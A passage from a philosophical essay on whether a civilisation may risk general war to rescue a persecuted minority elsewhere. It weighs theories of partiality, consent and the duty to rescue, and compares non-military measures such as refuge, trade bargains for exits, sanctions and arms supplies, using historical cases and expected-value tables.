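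Scheffler did not say what the number should be, and governments seem to use very large ones. Dallaire, who commanded the peacekeepers in Rwanda, recalled an American officer telling him that it would take 85,000 Rwandan deaths to justify risking the life of one American soldier. At that rate, saving B's entire minority would justify risking the lives of about 350 of A's soldiers. No plausible account of why people may favour themselves supports so high a figure.

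The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a different objection, that the multiplier also seems to permit harm. If a woman may keep her savings when they could save a stranger's life, the same arithmetic might allow her to kill a stranger to gain the same amount. Scheffler had doubted that anyone could justify a separate rule against doing harm, so he could not simply appeal to one. Most people accept such a rule, and A needs it. Without it, A's generals could use the multiplier to defend bombing from so high that they lose no pilots but hit many prisoners.

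Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, would set the weight at one. He argues that people's species and location are arbitrary coincidences, so neither makes their experiences count for more. People may still help their neighbours first if they can do the most good there. He also accepts that humanity might have to destroy itself for a species with better lives, which he describes as "just a particular case of sacrifice for the greater good". Nothing suggests that B's minority have better lives than A's people, so A would not have to destroy itself for them. On this view, A would owe them what it would owe its own citizens in the same camps, and it should accept ten million deaths at home if that were the only way to prevent eleven million in B.

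Baum's view would make A very cautious about general war. He estimates that a civilisation that spread through the galaxy could eventually use about 10²³ times the energy available on Earth, and he concludes that the priority today is to avoid catastrophes that would end civilisation. On this reasoning, A's survival matters mainly because of what A might become. If B could settle the galaxy equally well, A should fear a war that destroys both of them far more than one that destroys only A, though few of A's citizens would agree.

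They would have a reasonable objection. Which children a couple has is also a coincidence, but most people think the couple may feed those children before anyone else's. Steinhoff points out that parents who do this need not believe their own children are worth more. They are responding to a relationship, which still matters even though it began by chance. Fellow citizens also have a relationship, since they share laws and pay for each other's schools. That relationship is much weaker than a family's, though, so it may justify counting A's people twice or five times, but hardly thousands of times.

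### Why a government differs from a lone rescuer

A man who jumps into a river to save a stranger risks his own life, and others may admire him for it even if he had no duty to jump. A president who orders a rescue mostly risks other people's lives. Scheffler's argument allows individuals to make sacrifices beyond their duty, but it does not show that anyone may make that choice for someone else.

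The usual objection to wars of rescue is that a government holds power in trust for its citizens and may not sacrifice their lives for foreigners. Fitzmaurice, in *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire*, writes that accounts based on seventeenth-century natural law gave the state a primary duty to protect its subjects and a secondary responsibility for people elsewhere. The modern name for the problem is internal legitimacy, which *Is Unilateral Intervention Always Unethical?* defines as the requirement that a government not violate its own citizens' rights when it intervenes for foreigners.

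Allen Buchanan replied to the objection in a 1999 article. *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan, 2009) sets out his argument step by step. If the state were merely an association for its members' mutual advantage, it would have to pursue only their interests. But states must sometimes rescue foreigners, for instance from genocide, so the state must be more than such an association. Buchanan thought it made little difference if the association was democratic. Its government could then rescue foreigners when the voters wanted to, but on this view nothing would be wrong if every electorate always refused. He believed that everyone has a duty to help others gain institutions that protect their basic rights, as long as the burden is not excessive, and that the state is one means of carrying out this duty.

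Arvan objects to the first step. He argues that John Locke and John Rawls both saw the state as an association for mutual advantage, but one whose members already have duties to the rest of humanity. Such a state can serve its members and still have to rescue strangers. Arvan is probably right about both philosophers, but Locke's view does not support A taking large risks. In the *Second Treatise* he says that people must preserve the rest of mankind when their own preservation "comes not in competition".

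Buchanan and Arvan therefore agree on the main point. A trustee who manages a child's money has to pay the child's debts, but may not give the inheritance away out of generosity, however good the cause. Likewise, a government may rescue outsiders when its citizens owe them that help, but not out of generosity alone.

Glanville thinks citizens owe outsiders a great deal. He argues that human rights give everyone duties to protect people as well as to avoid harming them, so a war of rescue that is permissible is also obligatory. The usual reply, which Walzer gives, is that somebody ought to intervene in such cases but no specific state has to. Glanville answers that duties can fall on whoever has special ties to the victims or a special ability to help, or that institutions can assign them, as he thinks the African Union did when it claimed a right to intervene against genocide in its member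 states. In A's case the duty could hardly belong to anyone else, since no other civilisation is near enough to act, but this does not reduce the losses A would risk in a rescue.

### Whether a rescue can be optional

Kieran Oberman's *The Myth of the Optional War* (2015) draws a stricter conclusion from the difference between a government and a lone rescuer, arguing that a war of rescue is either required or forbidden, never optional. The argument depends on what Oberman calls the Cost Principle. As *Bringing the myth to life*, a draft reply to Oberman, explains it, a state may impose humanitarian costs on its citizens only if they already have a humanitarian duty to bear them. Every war of rescue imposes such costs, so the government must not fight if they exceed the citizens' duty, and must fight if they don't, since the citizens owe the victims that much.

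This changes the result of the smuggling example. If Scheffler's multiplier determines what A's citizens owe, A must smuggle people out at a weight of five but may refuse at a weight of ten. On Oberman's principle, a government that may refuse must refuse, because going ahead would mean making an optional sacrifice with other people's lives. Raising the weight from five to ten therefore turns a duty into a prohibition. Nobody can say which number is right, so A should look for operations for which both weights give the same answer.

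Steinhoff thinks the Cost Principle is false. A bomber pilot who attacks an important military target may be justified in killing a few bystanders, although the bystanders have no duty to let themselves be killed and may defend themselves. So it can be right to impose harm on people who have no duty to accept it. This is a good counterexample to the principle as a universal rule. But the pilot is justified because the attack brings a large benefit that could not be achieved with less harm, so the example does not show that a government may risk its citizens' lives for outsiders whenever it likes.

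*Bringing the myth to life* describes three kinds of war that might be optional even if the principle is true. In the first, volunteers take on whatever burden exceeds the citizens' duty. In the second, nobody knows whether the burden will exceed that duty. In the third, citizens could be required to support either of two wars but not both, so the government may apparently choose between them. The paper argues that Oberman needs further moral claims to rule these cases out, though it does not claim that any of them is conclusive.

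The first possibility would help A if the agents were the only people in danger, since all 500 could be volunteers and private donors could pay for their boats and forged papers. But B's missiles could also hit people who hadn't volunteered. The second is closer to A's real position, because A's estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of ten or more. That uncertainty may leave A's leaders some room for judgement, though other people would bear the risk of what they decide.

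Glanville and Oberman both conclude that permissible rescues are obligatory, but for different reasons. Glanville starts from what the victims can claim, and Steinhoff rejects that step. Steinhoff notes that many Western legal systems sometimes allow a person to harm one innocent to save several, but that none requires it. For example, a man may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but nobody would prosecute him for leaving it alone. This objection does not affect Oberman's argument, which starts from what the rescuer's own citizens can refuse. For an operation that endangers everyone in A, Oberman's argument is more persuasive than Glanville's, because most of those in danger have no way to opt out.

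### People who bear the risk without a say

Soldiers who volunteered for such missions have the weakest complaint about being put at risk. The philosopher James Pattison argues that soldiers who enlist today can expect to take part in humanitarian operations, so their role may require them to accept the danger. Steinhoff replies with the story of a Mexican actor who keeps ordering his bodyguards into gang fights to save passers-by. A new bodyguard could fairly refuse, because he contracted only to protect the actor. A could meet this objection by stating the duty in its soldiers' contracts and letting soldiers who are already serving decline these missions.

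Conscripts have not agreed to serve. People often defend conscription for national defence by saying that conscripts benefit from living in a country that can protect itself, but conscripts sent to a rescue in B get no such benefit. Grotius would have been less troubled by this, because he thought a ruler may compel subjects to perform duties of kindness, which equals may not demand from each other. Modern states do something similar when they tax people to fund foreign aid, though conscription may take someone's life rather than part of his income. Henry Shue, whose theory of basic rights many supporters of intervention rely on, thought that making some people give up their own basic rights so that others could enjoy theirs would be "a degrading inequality".

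John Lango suggests that a state's citizens might have a collective duty to intervene even though each of them is free to refuse. Steinhoff responds with an example in which ten people stand on a riverbank and one of them would have to risk his life to save a drowning stranger. He argues that if none of the ten has a duty to swim, the group has no duty either, and one of them cannot create one by forcing another into the water at gunpoint. That seems right when the danger falls entirely on one person, but it is less convincing when ten people could share a small danger, because each might have a duty to accept a tenth of it.

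A general war would put all of A's people in danger, including those who voted against the rescue. Fabre assumes for the sake of argument that the citizens of an intervening state consent, but notes that some people think intervention is wrong if even a minority refuses. Under that rule, no government of five billion people could ever intervene. Requiring only a simple majority seems too weak, though, since 51% of voters could expose the other 49% to a nuclear war for the benefit of foreigners.

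The size of the risk makes a large difference. If the smuggling adds one in 500,000 to the chance of a war that kills half of A's people, each person in A faces an extra one-in-a-million chance of death, about the same as the risk from a 370-kilometre car journey. Governments routinely impose risks of that size by building roads or approving factories, without asking everyone affected. The camp raids would expose each person to a one-in-forty chance of death, which no government could treat as an ordinary matter of policy. Even the small risk differs from traffic, because road deaths happen separately and the country carries on, whereas the deaths in a general war would come together and might destroy the country.

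Buchanan later proposed giving citizens more control. In a book chapter with the same title as his 1999 article, *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, he argues that humanitarian wars need special institutional processes for authorisation because a state's primary duty is to its own citizens. A might require a two-thirds vote in its parliament, or approval from a citizens' jury with access to secret intelligence. A public debate about smuggling would warn B's police, so A could instead debate the limits in advance and pass a law allowing certain kinds of operation up to a stated level of risk. Its intelligence services would then have to prove to a small committee that a particular plan stayed within the law.

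A's voters cannot authorise their government to endanger neutral peoples, who never chose that government and whom it does not represent. A famine like the one Xia's team modelled could reach these peoples too. During the Cold War, neutral Switzerland built shelters for most of its population in case other countries started a nuclear war. Neutral settlements near A and B might have to pay for similar protection because of a rescue they did not request.

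A's government may give more weight to its own citizens' lives when deciding whether to help. This does not excuse endangering neutrals, because A would then be imposing harm, not just declining to help. Steinhoff notes that most lawyers and philosophers think people should compensate an innocent person whose rights they override, even justifiably. Nobody could pay compensation after a general war, so if A intends to take the risk, it should spend money beforehand on food stores and shelters for neutral peoples and ask for their consent when secrecy allows. Those who refuse would have a serious complaint if A went ahead anyway, though perhaps not a decisive one if the risk to each of them was one in a million.

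Children cannot vote either, and they may make up a third of A's population. Parents decide on many risks for them, but mostly in the child's own interest. A mother may take her son on a long car journey to see his grandparents. It would be much odder for her to risk his life to save a stranger's child, unless his chance of dying was tiny. The same limit seems reasonable for a government that acts for children. It also has to consider that many of the prisoners in B's camps are children, whose risk of death is close to 80%.

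A general war would also affect future people. Some would be born to the survivors and grow up hungry in a ruined country, and they could make much the same complaint against A as living children could. Others would never be born, a loss that A has already had to consider in weighing the chance of extinction. But B's minority would also have descendants if it survived, so appealing to future generations does not automatically favour staying out.

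### What people say they would risk

Survey experiments can show how much danger people say they would accept. In *At Any Cost*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2023) asked 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 to choose between hypothetical strategies for the war against Russia. The strategies varied at random in how much territory and independence Ukraine would keep, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

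*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half the participants saw the original risks, which included up to 24,000 military deaths over three months and up to a 15% chance of a nuclear strike. The other half saw up to 160,000 military deaths over a year and up to a 45% chance of a strike.

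In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it left Russia in control of Ukraine's government than if it preserved full independence. In the later experiments the difference was about 31 points. The effect of giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk fell from 20 points to 12. The costs mattered much less. When the strategies offered different amounts of territory or independence, no increase in deaths or nuclear risk changed people's choices by as much as six points on average. Raising the highest nuclear risk from 15% to 45% increased its effect by only about four points. When participants could avoid a Russian-controlled government, 76% to 77% did so whatever the other costs, compared with 79% in 2022.

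Dill and colleagues found no sign that participants weighed these costs against the benefits, as the principle of proportionality would require. Participants did prefer fewer deaths when both strategies led to the same political and territorial outcome, so the costs did matter to them. The choices were hypothetical, however, and it is hard to know how participants understood a 45% chance of a nuclear strike. They may have imagined one bomb on a battlefield rather than the destruction of Kyiv.

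These Ukrainians were choosing risks for their own country to protect their own freedom. In the example, they are more like B's minority than A's citizens. The results support the presumption that people whose enemies threaten to destroy or subjugate them will accept great danger, so A should not refuse to help on the grounds that the minority would find a rescue too frightening. In an article that Interaksyon republished, the researchers argue that "a cost-benefit calculation from afar is unsound" if it ignores how much Ukrainians value their territory and independence. The researchers are right that outsiders cannot decide this value for Ukrainians, but McMahan's point about the danger to everyone else still stands.

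In 1998 and 1999, the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans how many American military deaths they would accept in three imaginary missions. The public's average answer was about 6,900 for stabilising a democratic government in Congo, 20,200 for defending Taiwan and 29,900 for stopping Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Senior and rising officers averaged only 284 for Congo. A few very large answers can raise such averages a lot, and the Congo mission was not quite a rescue from massacre. Still, people were apparently willing to accept some military deaths to help foreigners, though far fewer than for their own security.

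Support also tends to fall as real deaths accumulate. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. On this pattern, a rescue with 65% support after 100 casualties would have 50% after 1,000 and 35% after 10,000. A government that expected this might give up halfway, so A should include that risk when it estimates its chance of success. It should also not promise the minority more than its own voters are likely to support.

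None of these studies can show what people owe to strangers. If nine in ten of A's citizens refused to risk one agent to save thirty million people, Singer would say they were failing in their duty, and the poll would not prove him wrong. Nor would overwhelming support for a rescue give A any right to endanger neutrals. An average can also hide a minority's views. In the Ukrainian experiments, ethnic Russians objected much less to giving up territory than ethnic Ukrainians did, though both groups would have faced the same missiles.

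Surveys are more useful for finding out whether people consent, because consent does depend on what they want. A would have to ask its citizens before it acted and tell them honestly how likely they were to be killed. Voters who turn against a long war can make their government stop fighting, but they cannot withdraw their consent to a general war once the missiles have been launched.

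## Choosing means short of war

Bombing the camps would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented, but if A does nothing, B will go on killing 100,000 people a week. Short of war, A can shelter people who escape, publish evidence, bargain over trade, impose sanctions, withhold or offer technology, and arm the victims. Some of these measures have killed large numbers of civilians, and one helped cause a war between great powers, though people who oppose a war often recommend them as if they were harmless.

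### Why milder measures need their own test

James Pattison thinks philosophers have studied war closely but neglected almost everything governments do instead. In *The Alternatives to War*, a 2018 interview with John Krzyzaniak, he asks whether taking a measure is better than not taking it, and whether some other measure would be better still. These questions resemble just war theory's tests of proportionality and necessity. Pattison gives most weight to whether a measure works, but he also considers wrongs such as deceiving voters or using innocent people as a means.

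Pattison is not a pacifist, and thinks the interventions in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011 were justified. But he points out in his *Introduction* (Pattison, 2018) to a group of essays that nobody can know whether a war is just without knowing how good the alternatives are. A government that has tried only sanctions has not shown that war is its last resort.

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty required governments to explore every non-military option before fighting, and to have reasonable grounds for thinking that lesser measures would fail. It did not require them to try each one. That is sensible, because B would kill 7.8 million people while A tried six measures in turn for three months each. A should start several at once, and decide beforehand what would count as failure for each.

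### Refuge

In October 1943 the German occupiers of Denmark set out to arrest the country's Jews. Neutral Sweden, which was much weaker than Germany, announced that it would take them all in. Danes ferried about 7,200 Jews to Sweden, mostly in fishing boats, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. Germany did not retaliate against Sweden.

The great advantage of refuge is that people who reach safety stay alive whatever their persecutors decide later. The Danish rescue also depended on a narrow strait, a warning from a German official and half-hearted searches. A and B are on separate planets, with no such short crossing between them. Unless B agrees to let people go, A can openly shelter only those who are already off B's planet, and would have to smuggle out the rest.

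The host country bears most of the burden, since it has to provide housing and schools and sometimes faces resentment. The persecuting government may punish relatives who stayed behind, or put pressure on the host. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim people from western China, back to China. A Thai minister later said that other countries had offered to take them, but that Thailand feared Chinese retaliation. A is strong enough to resist such pressure. It should suspect that refuge is failing if fewer people arrive while reports show just as many trying to leave.

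### Publicity and evidence

B's government may depend on most of its people not knowing, or not wanting to know, about the camps. In August 1941 a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, preached against the Nazi killing of disabled patients, and British aircraft later dropped copies of his sermon over Germany. Three weeks after he spoke, Hitler stopped the main gassing programme, which had killed about 70,000 people, but doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. If A's satellites show a camp closing, A should check whether B has opened another before claiming success.

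Evidence can also serve later trials, even when a great power protects the accused. Russia and China blocked the Security Council from sending Syria's crimes to the International Criminal Court in 2014, so the UN General Assembly set up a body to collect evidence. In January 2022 a German court convicted Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, of crimes against humanity, but it could do so only because he had moved to Germany. B's leaders will stay at home, and the prospect of a trial may make them more determined to keep power.

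Publicity is most dangerous to witnesses, so A must leave out details that would identify them. It should also avoid hinting that rescue is coming, since Kuperman's work suggests that false hope can lead people into a revolt they cannot win. B will probably reply by publishing A's own abuses, as Russia did when the United States criticised it. Pattison told Krzyzaniak that flawed states should speak out despite the apparent hypocrisy, because upholding human rights norms is important.

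### Trade in exchange for exits

The United States once used trade to press an equally powerful government to let a minority leave. In August 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a "diploma tax" on emigrants with a higher education that could be many times their annual salary. Most of those affected were Jews. That October, American and Soviet officials signed a trade agreement that promised lower tariffs on Soviet goods. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying lower tariffs and government credits to any communist country that restricted emigration.

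William Korey's *Jackson-Vanik* is a friendly account by someone who took part in the discussions among American Jewish organisations. Jackson formally introduced his amendment on 15 March 1973, with the support of about three-quarters of the Senate. Within five days the Soviet Union let 44 educated Jews leave without paying the exit tax, and a journalist close to the KGB soon wrote that officials would stop enforcing it. The Forward reports that Brezhnev held a closed Politburo session about the amendment on 20 March. A month later more than a hundred Soviet Jewish activists urged American Jewish leaders to keep supporting the amendment, so it had the backing of some of the people who would suffer if it backfired.

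The attempt to turn this pressure into a lasting bargain failed. In 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested 45,000 exits a year, the senators wanted 75,000, and Jackson announced 60,000. Gromyko protested privately that his government had made no such promise. Congress then limited credits to $300 million over four years, although the Soviet Union had wanted more than $1 billion over three. The amendment became law in January 1975, and the Soviet government cancelled the trade agreement the same month.

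The table shows how many Jews and ethnic Germans left the Soviet Union each year. Each minority numbered nearly two million. West Germany relied on trade and quiet diplomacy and did not pass a law like Jackson's. The early figures come from a file in the Reagan Library and from Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*. Most of the later ones come from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*.

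| Year | Jews | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 341 |
| 1971 | 14,300 | 1,140 |
| 1972 | 31,300 | 3,418 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 4,487 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 6,517 |
| 1975 | 13,209 | 5,827 |
| 1976 | 14,261 | 9,704 |
| 1977 | 16,736 | 9,274 |
| 1978 | Nearly 29,000 | 8,455 |
| 1979 | 51,320 | 7,226 |
| 1980 | 21,471 | 6,954 |
| 1981 | 9,447 | 3,773 |
| 1982 | 2,688 | 2,071 |
| 1983 | 1,314 | 1,447 |
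| 1984 | 896 | 913 |
| 1985 | 1,140 | 460 |
| 1986 | 914 | 753 |
| 1987 | 8,155 | 14,488 |
| 1988, to September | Over 11,500 | 30,136 |

About 72,000 Jews left in 1989. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* gives 213,042 for 1990 and 179,720 for 1991.

President Nixon and Henry Kissinger thought the amendment was a blunder. In a conversation transcribed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Nixon warned that making the Soviet Union back down "before the whole world" would endanger further talks. Jewish emigration had already fallen by 40% in the first half of 1974, before the amendment became law, so the drop after 1973 supports him less than it seems to. Freedman adds that the 1973 Middle East war may have made Israel less attractive.

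Korey credits the amendment with keeping up the pressure that produced the 1979 peak in Jewish emigration. In an earlier interview, JTA's *Korey*, however, he thought it had been of limited use because the cap on credits left Moscow with little to gain. Freedman puts more weight on foreign policy as a whole, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted grain, technology and an arms treaty, and feared an American alliance with China. Monthly Jewish emigration rose from 1,899 in July 1978 to 4,197 in December, as Washington and Beijing prepared to establish full relations.

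Salitan thinks Western observers greatly overrated their own influence. German emigration fell after 1976 while relations with West Germany improved, and Jewish emigration rose while relations with the United States worsened. Salitan attributes the changes mainly to ethnic tensions, labour shortages and later Gorbachev's reforms. About 77% of the Jews who left in 1987 had been refused before, so the government was largely clearing a backlog.

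The figures for the Germans support Salitan on the big swings. Both groups almost stopped leaving in the early 1980s and both surged in 1987, which is hard to attribute to an American trade law. But the end of the diploma tax is hard to explain without Congress. Pressure probably worked when Soviet leaders wanted something specific and still expected to get it, though nobody can say how many emigrants were able to leave because of it.

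B's government might be easier to bargain with on this point, because it wants its minority gone. West Germany bought the freedom of about 33,000 political prisoners from East Germany between 1963 and 1989 for some 3.4 billion marks, mostly in goods, and kept the trade quiet for years. Pattison defends such secret incentives, arguing that giving a tyrant something he does not deserve is a much smaller wrong than bombing people. He suggests that voters could approve the general policy without hearing about each deal.

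B may seize more people to sell them. A should therefore pay only for people already in the camps, pay in food or medicine rather than fuel or trucks, and stop if arrests increase.

### East Timor and pressure on the powerful

Targeted sanctions aim at the people and institutions responsible for an abuse, for example by freezing officials' bank accounts or cutting off an army's supplies. The pressure on Indonesia in 1999 combined such measures with a threat to the whole economy. On 30 August the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence. The Congressional Research Service's *East Timor Crisis* describes how paramilitary groups backed by the Indonesian army responded with widespread violence.

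A warning in August had already failed. According to a report carried by APSN (1999), President Clinton sent Indonesia's president, B. J. Habibie, a letter implying that he might block international loans if the army did not control the militias. On 9 September Clinton suspended all military cooperation and said in a White House statement (1999) that future aid would depend on Indonesia's conduct. The Heritage Foundation's *Easing the Crisis in East Timor* notes that on the same day the International Monetary Fund suspended its payments. Clinton halted arms sales two days later. On 12 September Habibie agreed to admit peacekeepers, and an Australian-led force landed on 20 September.

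The loans probably mattered more than the weapons. *Clinton suspends U.S. military sales to Indonesia* (Holland, 1999) reported that the halt would affect about $100 million of purchases. The Arms Control Association quotes an official figure of roughly $440 million, part of which Indonesia had already received. Indonesia was relying on nearly $50 billion in loans to recover from the Asian financial crisis. Habibie had allowed the vote, so the pressure also helped him against generals who wanted to ignore the result.

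The Christian Science Monitor's *What made Indonesia accept peacekeepers* also credits the pressure, though some diplomats suspected then that Indonesia was only stalling. Campaigners quoted by Scoop feared that thousands of people had died because of the delay. Investigators later put the year's death toll at about 1,400, but the militias also destroyed most of the territory's buildings. The National Security Archive describes how the US government had worked for more than a year to keep its military ties with Indonesia despite growing evidence of abuses.

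A has no such hold over B, because B does not need A's loans. If A freezes the money of B's officials, B can do the same to A's. The lesson still applies that threats should come before the killing, and from someone who has something the other side badly wants.

### How often sanctions work and whom they hurt

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that 34% of 204 attempts to use sanctions were at least partly successful. The success rate was about 50% when the aim was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30% when it was to change a government. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier version of their data and accepted only five of the 40 claimed successes. He thought that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had not really given way.

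Thomas Biersteker and colleagues found in 2016 that the UN's targeted sanctions changed the target's behaviour about 10% of the time and limited what it could do about 27% of the time. Pattison says scholars still disagree on how to measure success. These averages also leave out cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. But a government that is exterminating people is a hard case, and A would be optimistic to expect even 10%.

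The largest recent estimate of the harm to civilians appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, and linked sanctions that governments impose without the UN to about 564,000 deaths a year, roughly half of them among children under five. They found no clear effect from UN sanctions. In 2021, Jerg Gutmann and colleagues had found that UN sanctions did more harm than American ones, cutting life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years compared with 0.4 to 0.5.

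Neither study can fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the wars and bad governments that provoke them. Governments under sanctions also have reason to exaggerate the harm. In the 1990s many people believed that sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children, partly because of a survey whose data Iraq's government had apparently falsified. The sanctions did real damage, but later surveys found no such rise in child deaths.

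Pierce concludes in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions* (1996) that a small military operation is sometimes preferable to sanctions that hurt a whole population. Some philosophers also object that an embargo meant to hurt people so that they put pressure on their rulers uses those people as a means. Pattison is unsure how strong this objection is when the motive is good. It would be stronger in B, where ordinary people have little power over the government and the police can give the minority's food to everyone else.

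Foreign measures over Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, have mainly avoided this problem by targeting officials and particular goods. From 2017 China held perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims there in camps. The UN human rights office reported in August 2022 that China's conduct might amount to crimes against humanity, but in October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

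In March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States imposed sanctions on a few Xinjiang officials. China immediately imposed its own on European politicians and scholars, and Chinese shopping sites dropped the clothing firm H&M, which had expressed concern about forced labour in Xinjiang. The European Parliament then froze an investment agreement with China. The United States went further in June 2022 by banning goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labour. By August 2025 its customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion, for checks.

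In early 2026 the American ban was still in force, and a European ban on all products of forced labour was due to begin in December 2027. China had lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in 2025 and on sitting British parliamentarians in January 2026. That month UN experts said forced labour programmes were continuing. Many of the camps had closed years earlier, but officials had moved large numbers of detainees into prisons or factory jobs. Foreign pressure may have hastened the closures, or China may have finished what it meant to do there.

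### Withholding and offering technology

A can refuse to sell B anything that helps it find, move or kill members of the minority. In February 2019 the American company Thermo Fisher stopped selling DNA equipment in Xinjiang, where police were collecting samples from Uyghurs. Later that year the United States restricted sales to Chinese makers of surveillance cameras and facial recognition software. Such bans do little harm to bystanders, and they keep the seller from taking part in the persecution. But a ban fails if the goods still reach B through other sellers, and Chinese police were still buying Thermo Fisher's equipment through other firms in 2021.

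Cutting off something that B's whole economy needs is far more dangerous. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, which was conquering China and had just moved troops into southern Indochina. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from America. Its leaders could withdraw, run out of fuel or seize oil in South-East Asia. They chose to seize it, and that December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. An equal can also retaliate in kind. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks.

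Offering technology may be more useful, particularly if it makes war less likely. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined American ones at a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data, in case a computer fault at the turn of the year caused a false alarm. A could offer B something similar. This would benefit B's murderous government, but it would not speed up the killing, and it would protect ten billion people. A could also include medical or farming technology in a bargain for exits, as long as it delivered the technology in stages.

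### Arms for Ukraine

Western governments feared that arming Ukraine might draw them into the war with Russia. In March 2022 the United States refused to pass Polish MiG-29 fighters on to Ukraine because Russia might see this as an escalation. Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s a year later. American rocket launchers arrived in June 2022, after Ukraine had promised not to use them to fire into Russia. Western tanks followed in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Days later Russia launched a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

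By the end of 2025 Russia had not used a nuclear weapon or openly attacked the NATO bases that the weapons passed through. It apparently retaliated in other ways. Western officials blamed Russian agents for parcels that caught fire at freight depots in Germany and England in July 2024. The original fears may have been exaggerated, in which case Ukraine lost people and territory while its supporters hesitated. Or sending weapons gradually may have let Russia get used to each one. Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't know how Russia would have responded to faster deliveries.

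The weapons helped Ukraine survive as an independent country, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that up to 325,000 Russian and 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died in the war. Pattison's *Introduction* raises the question of whether it is sometimes better to let a state win than to prolong a conflict. For Ukrainians, the answer depends partly on what they would suffer under occupation, which they are better placed than anyone else to judge.

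Another objection, which underlies the earlier comparison with a leaky lifeboat, is that outsiders who help at all must help enough. An arms supplier that never meant to send enough to win may only prolong the suffering of people who would otherwise have fled or negotiated. The objection is strong against vague promises and against sending arms that can prolong a war but not change its result. It is weaker if the supplier is honest about its limits and the victims still want the weapons. It hardly applies to offering refuge, since a child who escapes is no worse off if others cannot.

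Arms are least suitable for people like B's minority. Unlike Ukraine, the minority has no army, government or territory to defend, and most of its members are in camps or in hiding. A would know that supplying weapons was failing if B captured them, or if the police killed more people in districts where fighters had appeared.

### What A should choose

A can compare these measures the same way it compares the raids, although all the figures are guesses. If A does nothing, B will kill 24 million people on average. Ending the killing after one year would save 18.8 million of them. A general war would kill five billion.

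Suppose 100,000 members of the minority are away from B's planet, on ships and space stations. Each would have an 80% chance of dying if they went home, so sheltering them would save about 80,000 lives. Publishing the evidence might have a one in 500 chance of ending the killing after a year. A bargain might have a 10% chance of getting five million people out.

Refusing to sell parts and chemicals for the camps might slow the killing by 2%. That saves nobody if B eventually finishes the extermination. But A thinks there is a 40% chance that a coup or a change of policy will end it after three years. In that case, a 2% slowdown would leave about 300,000 more people alive, so the expected number saved is 120,000.

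A full embargo might have a 2% chance of ending the killing after a year, but if it killed one in 20,000 of B's people in that time, 250,000 would die. Supplying weapons might save 100,000 people who managed to hold out in remote areas. But if B responded by killing 5% faster, an extra 300,000 people would die on average, by the same reasoning as for the camp supplies.

| Measure | Lives saved on average | Deaths caused on average | Highest acceptable added risk of war |
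|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering people already outside B | 80,000 | Few | 1 in 62,500 |
| Publishing evidence | 37,600 | Few, if A protects witnesses | 1 in 133,000 |
| Bargaining for exits | 400,000 | Few, if B does not seize more people | 1 in 12,500 |
| Refusing supplies for the camps | 120,000 | Few | 1 in 42,000 |
| Full embargo | 376,000 | 250,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Arming the minority | 100,000 | 300,000 | None |

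Arming the minority would kill more people than it saved on average, even without the risk of war. The embargo would save only slightly more than it killed, and if its chance of success were 1% instead of 2%, it would kill more than it saved. Japan's response to an embargo in 1941 also suggests that this one would be dangerous. If it raised the risk of general war by a tenth of a percentage point, that added risk would kill five million people on average, about 40 times as many as the embargo could save.

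A cannot measure whether the other four measures add less risk than the table allows, but it can consider what each involves. Exits would take place with B's consent. Sheltering people and refusing to sell chemicals are decisions about A's own territory and goods, and governments have often made such decisions against powerful rivals without starting a war. Publishing evidence has the smallest margin, so A should publish only what it can prove and avoid calling for B's government to fall.

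Together the four would save about 640,000 people, less than 3% of those B is expected to kill. That is a terrible result, and A should not tell the minority otherwise. It is still better than the raids, which on A's figures would kill about 250 million people on average by raising the risk of war.

The measures can also interfere with each other. B's leaders may refuse to sell exits to a government that denounces them every night, as Nixon feared the Soviet leaders would. On these figures, the bargain is worth about ten times as much as the publicity, so A should open talks in secret and keep collecting evidence but withhold most of it. B may agree to talk only to gain time, so A should ask B to let 50,000 people leave in the first month. If they do not arrive, A should publish the evidence it has withheld.
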